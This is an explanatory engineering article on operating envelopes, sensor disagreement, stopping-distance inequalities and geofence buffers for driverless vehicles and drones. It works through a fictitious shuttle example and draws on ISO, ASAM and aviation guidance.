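# Operating envelopes, sensor disagreement and proximity limits for AI-controlled robots and vehicles

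## What the three kinds of limit are and how they depend on each other

Driverless taxis, delivery robots and a growing number of factory machines use learned controllers, which are software that chooses how the machine moves and whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data. Builders usually add safety limits that apply regardless of the controller's output. These limits set where and under what conditions the machine may act, what it does when its sensor readings conflict, and how close it may come to people and objects. Such limits are older than machine learning (fences around industrial robots, speed restrictions on railways), and much of the older engineering still applies. The three kinds of limit depend on the same few quantities, mainly speed, response time, braking and sensor range, so changing one limit usually requires changing another.

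### The limits on one machine

The example shuttle is a small driverless bus that runs between a railway station and a hospital at up to 40 km/h. It needs 0.5 s to respond to an obstacle, its brakes guarantee a deceleration of 4 m/s², and it has to stop with 2 m to spare. The shuttle and all its numbers are fictitious.

The shuttle's operating envelope is the stated set of places, conditions and machine states in which it may act on its own: certain streets, no snow, working brakes. The envelope includes a geofence, which is a geographical boundary, stored as coordinates or map data, that the shuttle may not cross. The term for an operating envelope in road-vehicle standards is operational design domain (ODD). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) counts the state of the driving system itself as part of the ODD, including vehicle speed and the system's computing and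 sensing capabilities. A shuttle can therefore leave its envelope without moving, for example if mud gets on its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, distinguishes the operational domain, which is everything the surroundings can present to a vehicle, from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the part the designers built the vehicle to handle. An ODD specification is the finite list of statements that defines this part. Shakeri's sample specification has three: motorways only, no pedestrians, and speeds up to 60 km/h. Each statement is either true or false at a given time and place, so designers can build a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds. The first job in setting limits is to decide what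 a full specification must contain.

Suppose the shuttle's camera reports a person at the kerb and its lidar reports an empty pavement. Sensors always differ a little, so sensor disagreement means a difference too large for their normal errors to explain. The shuttle needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which information it may still rely on and how fast it may go meanwhile. Some designs let sensors vote, but any rule has to yield a trusted detection range, which is the distance within which engineers can currently count on the system to detect a relevant obstacle. Sensors can also agree and still be wrong because of common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw makes several supposedly independent components fail together. For example, thick fog can stop both the camera and the lidar from detecting people, and both then report a clear road.

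The proximity limit is the smallest distance to a person or object that the shuttle may allow at its current speed. This distance increases more than proportionally with speed. When the shuttle can no longer continue its task within its limits, it needs a fallback, which is what it does instead. The fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a suitable place.

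### Why a learned controller needs them

In a conventional program, a reviewer can look for the line that makes the vehicle slow down near a crossing. A learned controller has no such line because its behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights adjusted by training. The code that runs those weights would look the same for a careful driver and a reckless one. Tests show what the controller does under the tested conditions, but nobody can tell from the code what it will do elsewhere.

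Tested conditions can be narrow. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception software, includes a case study of a detector that finds objects in lidar data. The case study assumes an operational design domain (ODD) consisting of the conditions in one public dataset: naturalistic driving in summer, in daytime and clear weather, in a small city modelled on Karlsruhe. Results on that dataset are weak evidence of how the detector would behave in sleet. An engineer who puts sleet outside the envelope doesn't need to know how the detector behaves in it, as long as something reliably stops the vehicle when sleet begins.

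The main attraction of a limit such as "Slow down when the trusted detection range falls below 23 m" is that one engineer can write it, a second can check it against the physics, and a third can test it on a track, all without examining the controller's internals. Broader requirements don't allow this. A draft UN regulation on automated driving calls for performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft to the treaty's parties on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Matching a competent human driver is a sensible standard for a whole vehicle, but it doesn't specify how many metres the shuttle needs in fog.

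The limit is not fully separate from learned software, though, because the trusted detection range usually depends on trained perception software. If that software overestimates how far it can detect a pedestrian, the limit's comparison uses too large a range and can let the shuttle proceed when it should not. Good benchmark results are only partly reassuring. *Infrastructure-Assisted Collaborative Perception in Automated Valet Parking* (2024) points out that a high average precision, the usual score for object detectors, does not guarantee safety in actual driving. A limit therefore makes safety depend less on the controller, but part of that dependence shifts to whatever measures the limit's inputs.

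### Parts that break and designs that fall short

If the shuttle's lidar stops sending data because a connector has corroded, the failure is a matter of functional safety. ISO 26262, the series of functional safety standards for road vehicles, defines the term as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The series adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems across industry, and covers both random hardware failures and systematic faults such as software bugs. Functional safety also provides the concept of a safety function, a part of the system whose only purpose is to keep or restore a safe state, engineered to a stated reliability. An emergency brake that acts on a runtime monitor's signal is an example of a safety function.

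Now suppose that the connector is sound and the lidar works as its maker intended, but fog scatters its light. A self-test finds no fault because there is none, yet the shuttle is still in danger. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards like this, which result from "functional insufficiencies". These are either gaps in the specification or limits of the technology, and ISO gives a sensor's limited perception range as an example. An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition in the surroundings activates it. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

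ISO treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as complementary. The ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended function is safe and looks for deviations from it, while ISO 21448 examines whether the intended function is safe. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO describes this question as especially relevant to machine learning. A trained detector, for example, can run without a software error and still miss a pedestrian in an unusual coat.

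*A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) describes a real design with this kind of flaw, an unmanned protective vehicle that follows a road-works vehicle along the hard shoulder of a motorway at up to 6.5 mph. The team's hazard analysis found dangerous scenarios in which no component failed. The construction workers' responsibilities were unclear, so someone could have switched on unmanned operation when the rules forbade it. An analysis of component failures alone would have left that hazard in place, even with high-quality software on fail-safe hardware. The team changed the definition of the function as a result.

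The distinction affects the choice of remedy. A second lidar of the same type helps with the corroded connector but does very little about fog, since both units lose range together. In fog, the machine should slow down or stop, and ISO 21448 accordingly lists functional restrictions among its measures. But the monitor and brake that enforce the restriction are also electronics and can break, so a limit needs both kinds of analysis.

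### Who takes over at a limit

The usual scale for driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and matters here only because it determines who performs the fallback. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which ISO and the engineering association SAE International published jointly in 2021, assigns that responsibility by level. At Levels 1 and 2, a human drives with assistance and must be ready to step in at any time. A Level 3 system drives itself within its ODD but may ask a person to take over when it fails or leaves the ODD. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. Level 5 has no ODD limit. The official text on driver control assistance in EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, places the legally important line between Levels 2 and 3, because assistance never replaces the driver and only the higher levels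 may permit the driver to disengage from the driving task.

Under the taxonomy, a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting a handover, to give the person time to take over. At 40 km/h, the shuttle travels 33 m in three seconds, which is more than it needs to stop. A person can therefore take over when the weather worsens, but not in time to avoid an obstacle 25 m ahead.

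The example shuttle carries passengers without a driver, so it is a Level 4 vehicle. In the taxonomy's example, such a vehicle might respond to a serious failure inside its geofenced city centre by switching on its hazard lights, pulling over to the shoulder, parking and calling for assistance. The taxonomy also allows a system to operate temporarily outside its ODD during the fallback, which is hard to avoid if fog has closed in and the shuttle is still 50 m from the kerb.

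### The inequality that links the limits

The shuttle should never go so fast that it cannot stop within the distance it can trust its sensors to cover. Call its speed $v$, its response time $t$, its guaranteed deceleration $a$ and its margin $m$. During the response time the shuttle has not begun to brake, so it travels $v t$. Braking to a standstill then takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which gives a braking distance of $v^2/2a$. These two distances together are the stopping distance. With the margin added, the trusted detection range $R$ must satisfy

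$$R \geq v t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the response distance is 5.6 m, the braking distance is 15.4 m and the margin is 2 m, for a total of about 23 m. At 20 km/h the total is under 9 m, because braking distance is proportional to the square of speed.

This condition involves all three kinds of limit. The right-hand side is the proximity limit for a stationary object in the shuttle's path. A person walking towards the machine adds a further term, which the separation formula for industrial robots includes. The rule for sensor disagreement has to supply the left-hand side. The operating envelope caps $v$ and justifies treating $t$ and $a$ as fixed numbers. If the brakes cannot deliver 4 m/s² on ice, the envelope has to exclude ice or set a lower speed for it.

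The required distance depends heavily on the deceleration. The vehicle in *The missing link* has the same top speed as the shuttle but an emergency deceleration of only 2.86 m/s². With the shuttle's response time and margin, it would need 29 m, or 38 m if it braked at the comfortable rate of 2.01 m/s². *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) makes a similar calculation using road friction instead of a guaranteed deceleration, and gets 25.84 m for a human driver at 30 mph on dry asphalt with a one-second reaction time. For an automated vehicle, the reaction time is the time its perception software takes to detect and classify the object. This can increase, for instance when someone deliberately interferes with the sensors.

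Fog, a distrusted sensor and a nearby person each enter the inequality at a different place. Suppose that fog cuts the trusted detection range to 15 m. Suppose, separately, that the shuttle stops trusting its lidar and waits for more camera images before it acts, which doubles the response time to 1 s. And suppose that the operator requires a margin of 5 m when someone is standing close to the shuttle's path. Solving for $v$ gives the highest permissible speed in each case, rounded down:

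| Situation | What changes | Range needed at 40 km/h | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | nothing; $R$ = 23 m | 23.0 m | 40 km/h |
| Fog | $R$ falls to 15 m | 23.0 m | 30 km/h |
| Distrusted lidar | $t$ rises to 1 s | 28.5 m | 34 km/h |
| Person close to the path | $m$ rises to 5 m | 26.0 m | 36 km/h |
| All of these together | $R$, $t$ and $m$ | 31.5 m | 20 km/h |

If the shuttle stayed at 40 km/h in the fog, it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 25 km/h. The last row, where all the conditions hold at once, is easy to get wrong. A designer who set a separate speed limit for each condition and applied the lowest would allow 30 km/h, but at that speed the shuttle needs 22 m to stop and has only 15 m.

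The table also makes the shuttle look better than it would be in practice, because losing a sensor usually reduces sensing range as well as adding delay. In the valet-parking study, a vehicle facing a crossing pedestrian had a maximum safe speed of 6 m/s with a camera and lidar, and 3 m/s with the camera alone. When the hazard was a turning vehicle, the lidar made a difference of only 1 m/s. A sensor's value seems to depend a good deal on the situation, so a single speed reduction for losing the lidar is likely to be too strict in some places or too lax in others.

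A UN working group considered the same relationship in 2021, when it discussed higher speeds for automated lane keeping. Its agenda included strategies for adapting speed when braking performance or detection range is impaired, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle regulation. The group made no decision at that session.

Range can also shrink when every sensor is working properly. Bagschik and colleagues describe a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph while a parked van hides two people waiting to cross. The vehicle cannot detect them, so its trusted range towards the crossing ends at the van. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) gives figures for a comparable case, in which a large recreational vehicle is parked beside a 50 km/h road with 1 m of lateral clearance. Under the paper's example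 assumptions, the automated vehicle has to begin slowing about 20 m before the parked vehicle and may have to drive at less than 1 m/s for a short stretch.

Few operators would accept walking pace past every parked van. Bagschik and colleagues observe that the most cautious policy would be a full stop at every such crossing, whereas human drivers pick a speed that reflects the risk they accept. For an automated vehicle, that choice has to be made explicitly, and there is no common definition of acceptable risk to base it on. Bagschik and colleagues ask that designers at least model and document the boundary. The inequality gives the speed that follows from an assumption about hidden people, but someone still has to choose that assumption.

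Work on a real machine starts with writing the envelope and drawing its geographical boundary. The next steps are detecting departures from the envelope, handling sensors that disagree, and computing distances for robots and for road vehicles. After that, the work is to keep a learned controller within those limits, choose a fallback, test the machine, and set rules for changing the envelope once the machine is in service.

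## Writing the operating envelope

Writing an operating envelope takes five steps. The engineer lists the attributes that could affect safety, such as road type, rain and traffic, sets a measurable threshold for each, rules out dangerous combinations, decides how a person or system will observe each attribute in service, and records the evidence behind each threshold. The engineer usually has to revisit earlier steps. For instance, if no person or system can observe an attribute, the engineer has to go back and choose a different one.

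*Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) is the international standard for this work. It defines two sets of conditions besides the ODD. The target operational domain is the set of conditions the system will meet where an operator deploys it, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The example shuttle's ODD excludes snow, but its target domain includes a few snowy days each winter, so the operator can work out before buying it how many days a year it will stay in the depot.

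ISO is inconsistent about whether the target domain or the ODD should be larger. It describes the target domain as often wider than the ODD, but a little later says the ODD can generally be expected to contain the target domain. For a vehicle that runs outdoors all year, it is safer to assume that the target domain is wider, because the designers then have to provide a fallback for the conditions outside the ODD.

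### Listing the attributes

ISO sorts attributes into three groups. Scenery covers everything with a fixed location, such as zones, road types, lane widths, junctions and surfaces. A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery because it stays in the same location. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed. An operating envelope also has to cover the vehicle's internal condition, which ISO deals with in an annex.

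The same three groups appear in an earlier British specification, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), whose technical author was Khastgir. The British Standards Institution (BSI) has since replaced that edition with a guide to applying ISO 34503, removing the material that the ISO standard replaced (BSI, *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide*, 2025). ISO 34503 is still in its first edition, of August 2023. An engineer starting today should take the attribute list from ISO 34503, though Khastgir's numerical classes for rain, wind and light remain useful.

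Two of ISO's rules can make an envelope wider than its author intended. Under the first, allowing a general attribute also allows everything classified under it, so "rain: yes" includes a cloudburst, which in Khastgir's classes means more than 100 mm/h. Under the second, allowing a zone also allows everything inside it that the text does not exclude, so the shuttle may use a level crossing in its zone unless the text rules it out.

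It is harder to decide whether an event belongs in the operating envelope than whether a condition does. In DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), the French transport ministry leaves events such as a child running into the road to test scenarios, even though they matter a great deal to safety. The ministry argues that if the envelope included some events and omitted others, a vehicle would be highly automated for some hazards and only partly automated for others, and no driver could keep track of which hazards were which. It admits that the line between events and conditions is blurred. Poor visibility and dense traffic are lasting conditions, but they matter largely because they hide such events or make them more frequent.

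### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

A restrictive specification allows only what it names, while a permissive one allows everything except what it names. ASAM, an industry association that standardises data formats for vehicle development, gives the example of a blank document, which allows every attribute on the underlying list in permissive mode and none in restrictive mode. ASAM also points out that leaving lane width out of a permissive envelope amounts to claiming that the vehicle can handle any width on the list, and few vehicles of ordinary size could use a 1.5 m lane.

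The choice between a permissive and a restrictive envelope matters most for conditions the engineers overlooked, but it only makes a difference if the condition is on the attribute list. Volcanic ash is on Khastgir's list. If the shuttle's engineers forget to mention it, the shuttle can drive through ash under a permissive envelope but not under a restrictive one. A mirrored shopfront that deflects lidar beams has no attribute of its own and counts only as a building. Buildings are allowed, so every check passes and the shuttle drives on under either kind of envelope.

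So a restrictive envelope protects against gaps in the document but not against gaps in the attribute list. ASAM holds that no attribute list can be exhaustive, so it measures an envelope's completeness only against the chosen list. Catching the mirrored shopfront requires a monitor that detects unfamiliar sensor data, which is part of detecting departures from the envelope.

Restrictive envelopes can also halt a machine over a harmless omission, and ASAM's concept paper for its envelope format calls for a mixture of both approaches. Restrictive still seems the better default for safety limits, because an error in a restrictive envelope leaves passengers complaining about a parked shuttle, whereas an error in a permissive one may leave the shuttle moving at 40 km/h in conditions it cannot handle.

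### Thresholds from hazards and from sensors

ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute. Some of the numbers come from hazard analysis, which works backwards from the harm. The shuttle hits someone if it cannot stop in time, and its 23 m requirement relies on a deceleration of 4 m/s². On a level road, the tyres can brake that hard only if the friction coefficient (the ratio of grip to weight) is at least 4/9.81, or about 0.41.

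The shuttle cannot measure the friction of a road it has not reached. DGITM says an attribute must be measurable and observable by the system or, failing that, by something outside the vehicle. The shuttle's team therefore uses observable substitutes for friction: an air temperature of at least 3 °C, and an inspection for standing water before service starts. The 3 °C limit includes some allowance for bridges, which can freeze while the air is still above zero.

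Visibility shows how to derive a threshold from sensor performance. Khastgir recommends measuring fog by its meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which the air cuts a beam of lamplight to 5% of its original strength. If that range is $V$, the share of light left after a path of length $x$ is

$$T = 0.05^{\,x/V}$$

A lidar's light travels to the pedestrian and back. If the pedestrian is at half the optical range, the round trip is $V$, so the fog leaves only 5% of the light, before any loss to a dark coat. Suppose fog-chamber tests show that the shuttle reliably detects a pedestrian in dark clothing only up to half the optical range. Detection at 23 m then requires an optical range of 46 m.

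The instrument that measures the fog has errors of its own. Suppose that it can read up to 20% too high. A reading of 46 m could then mean a true range of 38 m, and the shuttle would detect the pedestrian at only 19 m. The reading therefore has to satisfy

$$V_{\text{read}} \geq \frac{23\ \text{m}}{0.5} \times 1.2 = 55.2\ \text{m}$$

The team rounds this up to 60 m. In the worst case, a reading of 60 m corresponds to a true range of 50 m and detection at 25 m, which leaves 2 m for patches of denser fog. At 30 km/h the shuttle needs about 15 m, and the same calculation gives 36 m, so the team could also let the shuttle run at that speed in thicker fog.

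The factor of one half is the least reliable number in this derivation. The optical range describes visible light, but many lidars use infrared, and Khastgir notes that the effect of particles on a sensor depends on the sensor's wavelength and the sizes of the particles. The factor has to come from tests with the shuttle's own sensors, ideally in more than one kind of fog.

### What "light rain" leaves out

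"No heavy rain" can mean different things to different engineers. Khastgir's heavy rain starts at 7.6 mm/h, while a sample definition in ASAM's concept paper requires more than 5 mm/h and drops larger than 1 mm. A rate alone is still not enough, because rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres. Khastgir therefore also requires the time interval and area over which the rate was measured, and warns that the rain falling on the vehicle may be much heavier than the stated average.

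A learned controller adds another mismatch, because its perception software usually receives images and lidar returns, not a rain rate. Those inputs depend on drop size, spray from other vehicles, daylight and water on the lens. Suppose the shuttle's training set contains 40,000 images labelled "light rain", all recorded on grey afternoons in drizzle below 1 mm/h. The envelope also allows "light rain", which in Khastgir's classes runs up to 2.5 mm/h and can fall at dusk. The training data would then leave out much of what the envelope allows, even though both use the same label.

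Comparing labels will not reveal this, so the team has to store the rain rate, light level and sensor set-up with each training sample and compare those ranges with the envelope's. It can then either cut the entry to 1 mm/h or record more data in rain.

### Thresholds from recorded data

Engineers can also derive the envelope itself from records of past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a method for doing so, with older systems and poorly understood environments in mind. Each recorded condition is a point in a space that has one dimension per attribute. The method places a smooth bump on each point $x_i$, with a height of 1 at the point itself and a height close to 0 far away:

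$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width of the bump in each dimension. Points with close neighbours get wide bumps and isolated points get narrow ones, so a single odd record cannot open up a large region. A new condition $x$ then receives a combined score from all $N$ points:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

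For example, if two recorded points contribute 0.6 each, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues choose the threshold using records they left out when building the score, so that the method wrongly excludes at most a set share of similar records. If engineers already know that a condition is out of bounds, the method shrinks the bumps that contribute most to its score until the score is close to zero.

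The main test used two prototype parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose true ODDs were known. The records supplied 622,110 points for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD, compared with 79% of all vertical test conditions and 74% of all horizontal ones. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of similar records, the method recognised only 59% of the valid vertical test conditions and 46% of the valid horizontal ones. The 10% applies to conditions like those in the records, and the recorded aircraft had never entered large parts of the ODD.

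Christensen and colleagues also compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. They removed one region from the vertical ODD and tested points inside that region. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of them, while the new method wrongly accepted 4.2%. The new method's error rate fell to 0.55% once the team supplied that region's points as known exclusions. A convex hull spans any gap in the data, including gaps that exist because the conditions there are dangerous.

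The method errs mostly on the side of caution, which suits a restrictive envelope. Its main weakness is that it finds conditions where data are dense, and those conditions are not necessarily safe. If the shuttle's test drivers had taken it through thick fog at 40 km/h every November and avoided accidents only by luck, the method would put thick fog inside the envelope. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they have not tested the method when operating conditions drift away from the records or when someone mislabels the data. It seems sensible to allow a condition only when the physics and the records both support it.

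### An envelope for the shuttle

The shuttle's team must account for combinations of conditions before it can fill in the envelope. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees braking at 4 m/s² in rain up to 2.5 mm/h but only 3 m/s² in heavier rain. With a detection range of 23 m, the inequality then allows 35 km/h in the heavier rain. Suppose also that under weak street lighting, between 5 and 20 lux, the shuttle detects a pedestrian in dark clothing at 18 m. With full braking, the inequality allows 34 km/h, and the team sets the limit at 30 km/h.

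For heavier rain and weak light together, the inequality gives 30 km/h with about 0.3 m to spare. This figure is correct only if rain at night does not shorten the 18 m further, which nobody has measured. The team therefore forbids the combination until someone measures that effect.

| Attribute | Allowed | How observed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped streets between station and hospital; no level crossing | Positioning system and stored map | Survey of every street |
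| Road surface | Air at 3 °C or above; no snow or standing water | Thermometer; inspection before service | Friction of 0.41 needed for 4 m/s² |
| Visibility | Reading of 60 m or more | Visibility sensor on the shuttle | Fog-chamber tests; 20% error allowance |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h; at most 35 km/h above 2.5 mm/h | Rain gauge on the shuttle, one-minute average | Wet braking tests; extended training data |
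| Light | 5 lux or more; at most 30 km/h below 20 lux | Light sensor | Night detection tests |
| People nearby | Up to 30 within 25 m | Perception software; calendar of local events | Crowd tests |
| Machine | Up to 40 km/h; brake and sensor self-tests passed | Speed sensor; self-tests | Stopping distance of 21 m plus 2 m margin |
| Combinations | No two of these together: rain above 2.5 mm/h, visibility below 1 km, light below 20 lux | The same sensors | Tests covered each condition only singly |

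The geofence will need its own margin, and the rain and light readings will need error allowances like the one for visibility. The limit on people is there because, as DGITM notes, road users in a dense group can hide one another from the sensors.

The light entry could specify operating hours. A timetable is easy to enforce and to explain to passengers, but it only approximates the light level. Khastgir defines day as above 2,000 lux and night as below 1 lux, with low light in between, and a fixed closing time can fall in any of the three depending on the season. A timetable based on the earliest sunset of the year would be safe on clear days, but it would prevent service on many bright summer evenings. The vehicle would still need the sensor for conditions such as a dark thunderstorm at noon.

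Each entry in the evidence column also needs a date and a software version. Shakeri points out that an ODD changes whenever the sensors or the system's design change. If the team updates the pedestrian detector, the evidence for visibility, light and people no longer applies to the vehicle on the road, and someone has to repeat those tests.

Khastgir reproduces a similar envelope from the Capri project, which ran a trial away from public roads at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The vehicle could use only spaces shared with pedestrians, in winds of up to 15 m/s, rain of up to 10 mm/h, and light or moderate snow. The envelope exists as a checklist and as a text, which conflict on snow and standing water. The checklist allows both in "small depths only" but gives no figure, while the text allows both with no limit on depth.

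### Envelopes that software can check

Another of Khastgir's sample definitions allows curves with a "radius of curvature" of less than 1/500 m, which literally permits only bends with a radius under 2 mm. The intended limit was presumably a radius of at least 500 m. A human reader corrects such a slip without noticing it, but a program that generates tests or compares the envelope with live sensor readings would apply the limit as written.

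ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD standard in April 2025 so that companies could exchange envelopes without retyping them. The standard defines a common data model, so a company can convert one envelope between a structured text file, a spreadsheet and a language for test scenarios. Generating Capri's checklist and text from the same master file would have kept them consistent with each other.

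Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler approach in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, using a language that Apple developed for writing configuration files. They turned ISO's attribute list into a template in which every attribute has a type and, where useful, a permitted range and a default. Lane width, for instance, must be between 2.7 and 3.2 m and defaults to 2.7 m. Driving on the left or right has no default, so Pkl produces no envelope if the author omits it. When the team entered a speed limit of 31 against a maximum of 30, Pkl reported an error at that line and produced no file.

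Skoglund and colleagues judged their template against eight criteria of their own and found that it met five and partly met three. Reviewers can read the output as a tree diagram, but someone still has to carefully translate each ISO definition into Pkl. Pkl does not keep a history of changes, so a separate tool has to record the reasons and approvals for each edit. Checks during driving remain future work.

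Software of this kind finds contradictions, missing entries and values out of range, but it cannot check whether the range itself is correct. If an engineer enters 40 km/h as the shuttle's maximum speed when the brakes can support only 30, a speed limit of 40 passes every check. The software is still useful because an envelope with dozens of linked entries is hard to keep consistent by hand, particularly once people start to revise it.

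### Whether an open world can be listed

ISO and ASAM both accept that nobody can list everything a street may contain, which leads to the common objection that a written envelope gives false comfort. ISO states that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain, and concludes that the boundary must be objective and the system must have a fallback for when it leaves the envelope.

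The usual reply is that an incomplete envelope still reduces what the developer has to demonstrate. In ASAM's example, a manufacturer whose ODD excludes motorways and speeds above 50 km/h can leave high-speed motorway tests out of its catalogue. Skoglund and colleagues likewise expect a clear envelope to reduce physical testing substantially.

The reply is stronger than it first appears, because a broad exclusion also removes hazards nobody has imagined. A shuttle that never enters a motorway is safe from every hazard peculiar to motorways, including those nobody has listed. This works only if something reliably keeps the shuttle off the motorway, and the exclusion does not eliminate all testing. ISO calls for testing at the boundary and outside it, for example to confirm that the system does not start where it should not.

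The objection still applies to the streets that remain inside the envelope. The mirrored shopfront is between the station and the hospital, and the table has no entry for it. Narrowing the envelope reduces the number of such surprises but cannot eliminate them, and each reduction also removes some of the service. If the operator kept narrowing it, the shuttle would be very safe but would rarely run. How far to narrow the envelope therefore depends on how well the shuttle copes with surprises inside it, which cannot be determined from the envelope alone.

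## Setting geographical limits

The operating envelope lists the streets that the shuttle may use, and an engineer has to turn that list into a boundary that software can enforce. A geofence needs an outer line that the vehicle must never cross and an inner line at which it starts to react. There must be a buffer between them because the vehicle travels some distance between starting to react and stopping.

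### Sizing the buffer

The buffer has to absorb the error in the vehicle's measured position and the whole stopping distance. If $e$ is the largest position error, the width is

$$b = e + vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The buffer omits the shuttle's 2 m margin because that margin protects people in the shuttle's path. If something beyond the boundary needs a gap, the engineer can move the outer line instead. If the measured position is never more than 0.5 m off, the buffer is 0.5 + 5.6 + 15.4 = 21.5 m at 40 km/h and 0.5 + 1.4 + 1.0 = 2.9 m at 10 km/h.

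A speed limit near the line can therefore replace most of the width. Suppose the hospital stop is 6 m from the outer line, with an ambulance yard beyond. With a fixed buffer of 21.5 m, the shuttle could never reach the stop. The engineer can instead let the highest permissible speed fall with the distance $d$ between the front bumper and the outer line:

$$v_{\max}(d) = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2(d-e)}{a}} - t\right)$$

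This gives speed limits of about 25 km/h at 10 m from the line and 17 km/h at 6 m. The shuttle still has to begin slowing 21.5 m out, but it can now carry passengers through that space. The speed limit then becomes part of the geofence and must be as reliable as the brakes. If the limit failed and the shuttle began to react only 2.9 m from the line at 40 km/h, it could overshoot by 18.6 m.

These figures assume the shuttle is heading straight for the line. On most streets it drives alongside the boundary, so only part of its stopping distance carries it toward the line. If it veers off by 10° at 40 km/h, it needs about 4.1 m of clearance, but at 30° it needs 11 m. The smaller figure is safe only if something limits how sharply the learned controller can swerve and the steering cannot jam at a larger angle.

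### Drones, the best-specified case

Aviation authorities have written down more of this arithmetic than road regulators have. Their common method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains it using three nested zones. The flight geography is the space where the drone flies in normal conditions. The contingency volume surrounds it and is where the drone may go while it reacts to something abnormal and returns. The ground-risk buffer is a further strip on the ground, wide enough to contain a drone that falls out of the contingency volume.

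The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) gives formulas for all three, based on a method from Germany's aviation authority. In the first example in FOCA's *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), a multicopter 1.5 m across flies at 10 m/s and up to 80 m above land that the operator controls. The width of the contingency volume is a sum:

| Part of the width | Distance |
|---|---|
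| Satellite positioning error | 3 m |
| Error in holding position | 3 m |
| Map error | 1 m |
| Reaction time of one second | 10 m |
| Braking to a hover | 5.1 m |
| Total | 22.1 m |

The braking entry uses the same formula as the shuttle's. A multicopter brakes by tilting, and at a tilt of $\theta$ its deceleration is $g\tan\theta$, which at 45° equals $g$, or 9.81 m/s². Instead of calculating the braking distance, operators may use the distance flown in ten seconds at cruise speed, which here would be 100 m. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so it has to turn back. For these aircraft, FOCA uses the turn radius, $v^2/(g\tan\phi)$, with a roll angle $\phi$ of at most 30°. At 30 m/s and 30° of roll, the radius is 159 m and the contingency volume is 196 m wide.

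The ground-risk buffer exists because a drone that loses power keeps moving forwards as it falls. In FOCA's example, the top of the contingency volume is 93.1 m above the ground, including allowances for altitude error, reaction and an upward escape. A fall from there takes 4.4 s without air resistance, so the drone travels 43.6 m forwards. Adding half its width gives a buffer of 44.3 m. FOCA also accepts a simpler "1:1" rule, under which the buffer's width equals the contingency volume's height plus half the drone's width, or 93.9 m in this example.

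A parachute softens the impact but doesn't necessarily shrink the buffer, because in FOCA's parachute formula the wind carries the drone sideways for the whole descent. If the wind speed and descent speed are both 5 m/s, the drone drifts 93 m.

The contingency volume and the buffer together take up 66.4 m on each side. A field 200 m across leaves a strip 67 m wide for normal flight, which is why FOCA advises operators with a fixed site to start at its outer edge and work inwards. Even if only the buffer reaches into a populated area, FOCA assesses the entire operation as a flight over a populated area.

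FOCA's guide follows SORA 2.0. A later edition, JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), changes the ground-risk assessment mainly by moving from qualitative to quantitative indicators, according to EASA. Operators must check which edition their local authority applies before copying any of these numbers.

### Where to enforce the line

The boundary is easiest to enforce in the route planner, which excludes streets outside it from every route. This is enough while the shuttle follows its route, but it doesn't stop the learned controller from swerving into a side street.

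An onboard check catches the swerve by comparing the measured position with a stored boundary many times a second. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, include geofencing in a machine-readable envelope, which their software converts into a runtime monitor. The format accepts both a warning bound and a hard bound, so a geofence could have a warning line and a hard limit. But their two drone and aircraft cases limited altitude, speed and tilt, so the geofencing still needs to be tested.

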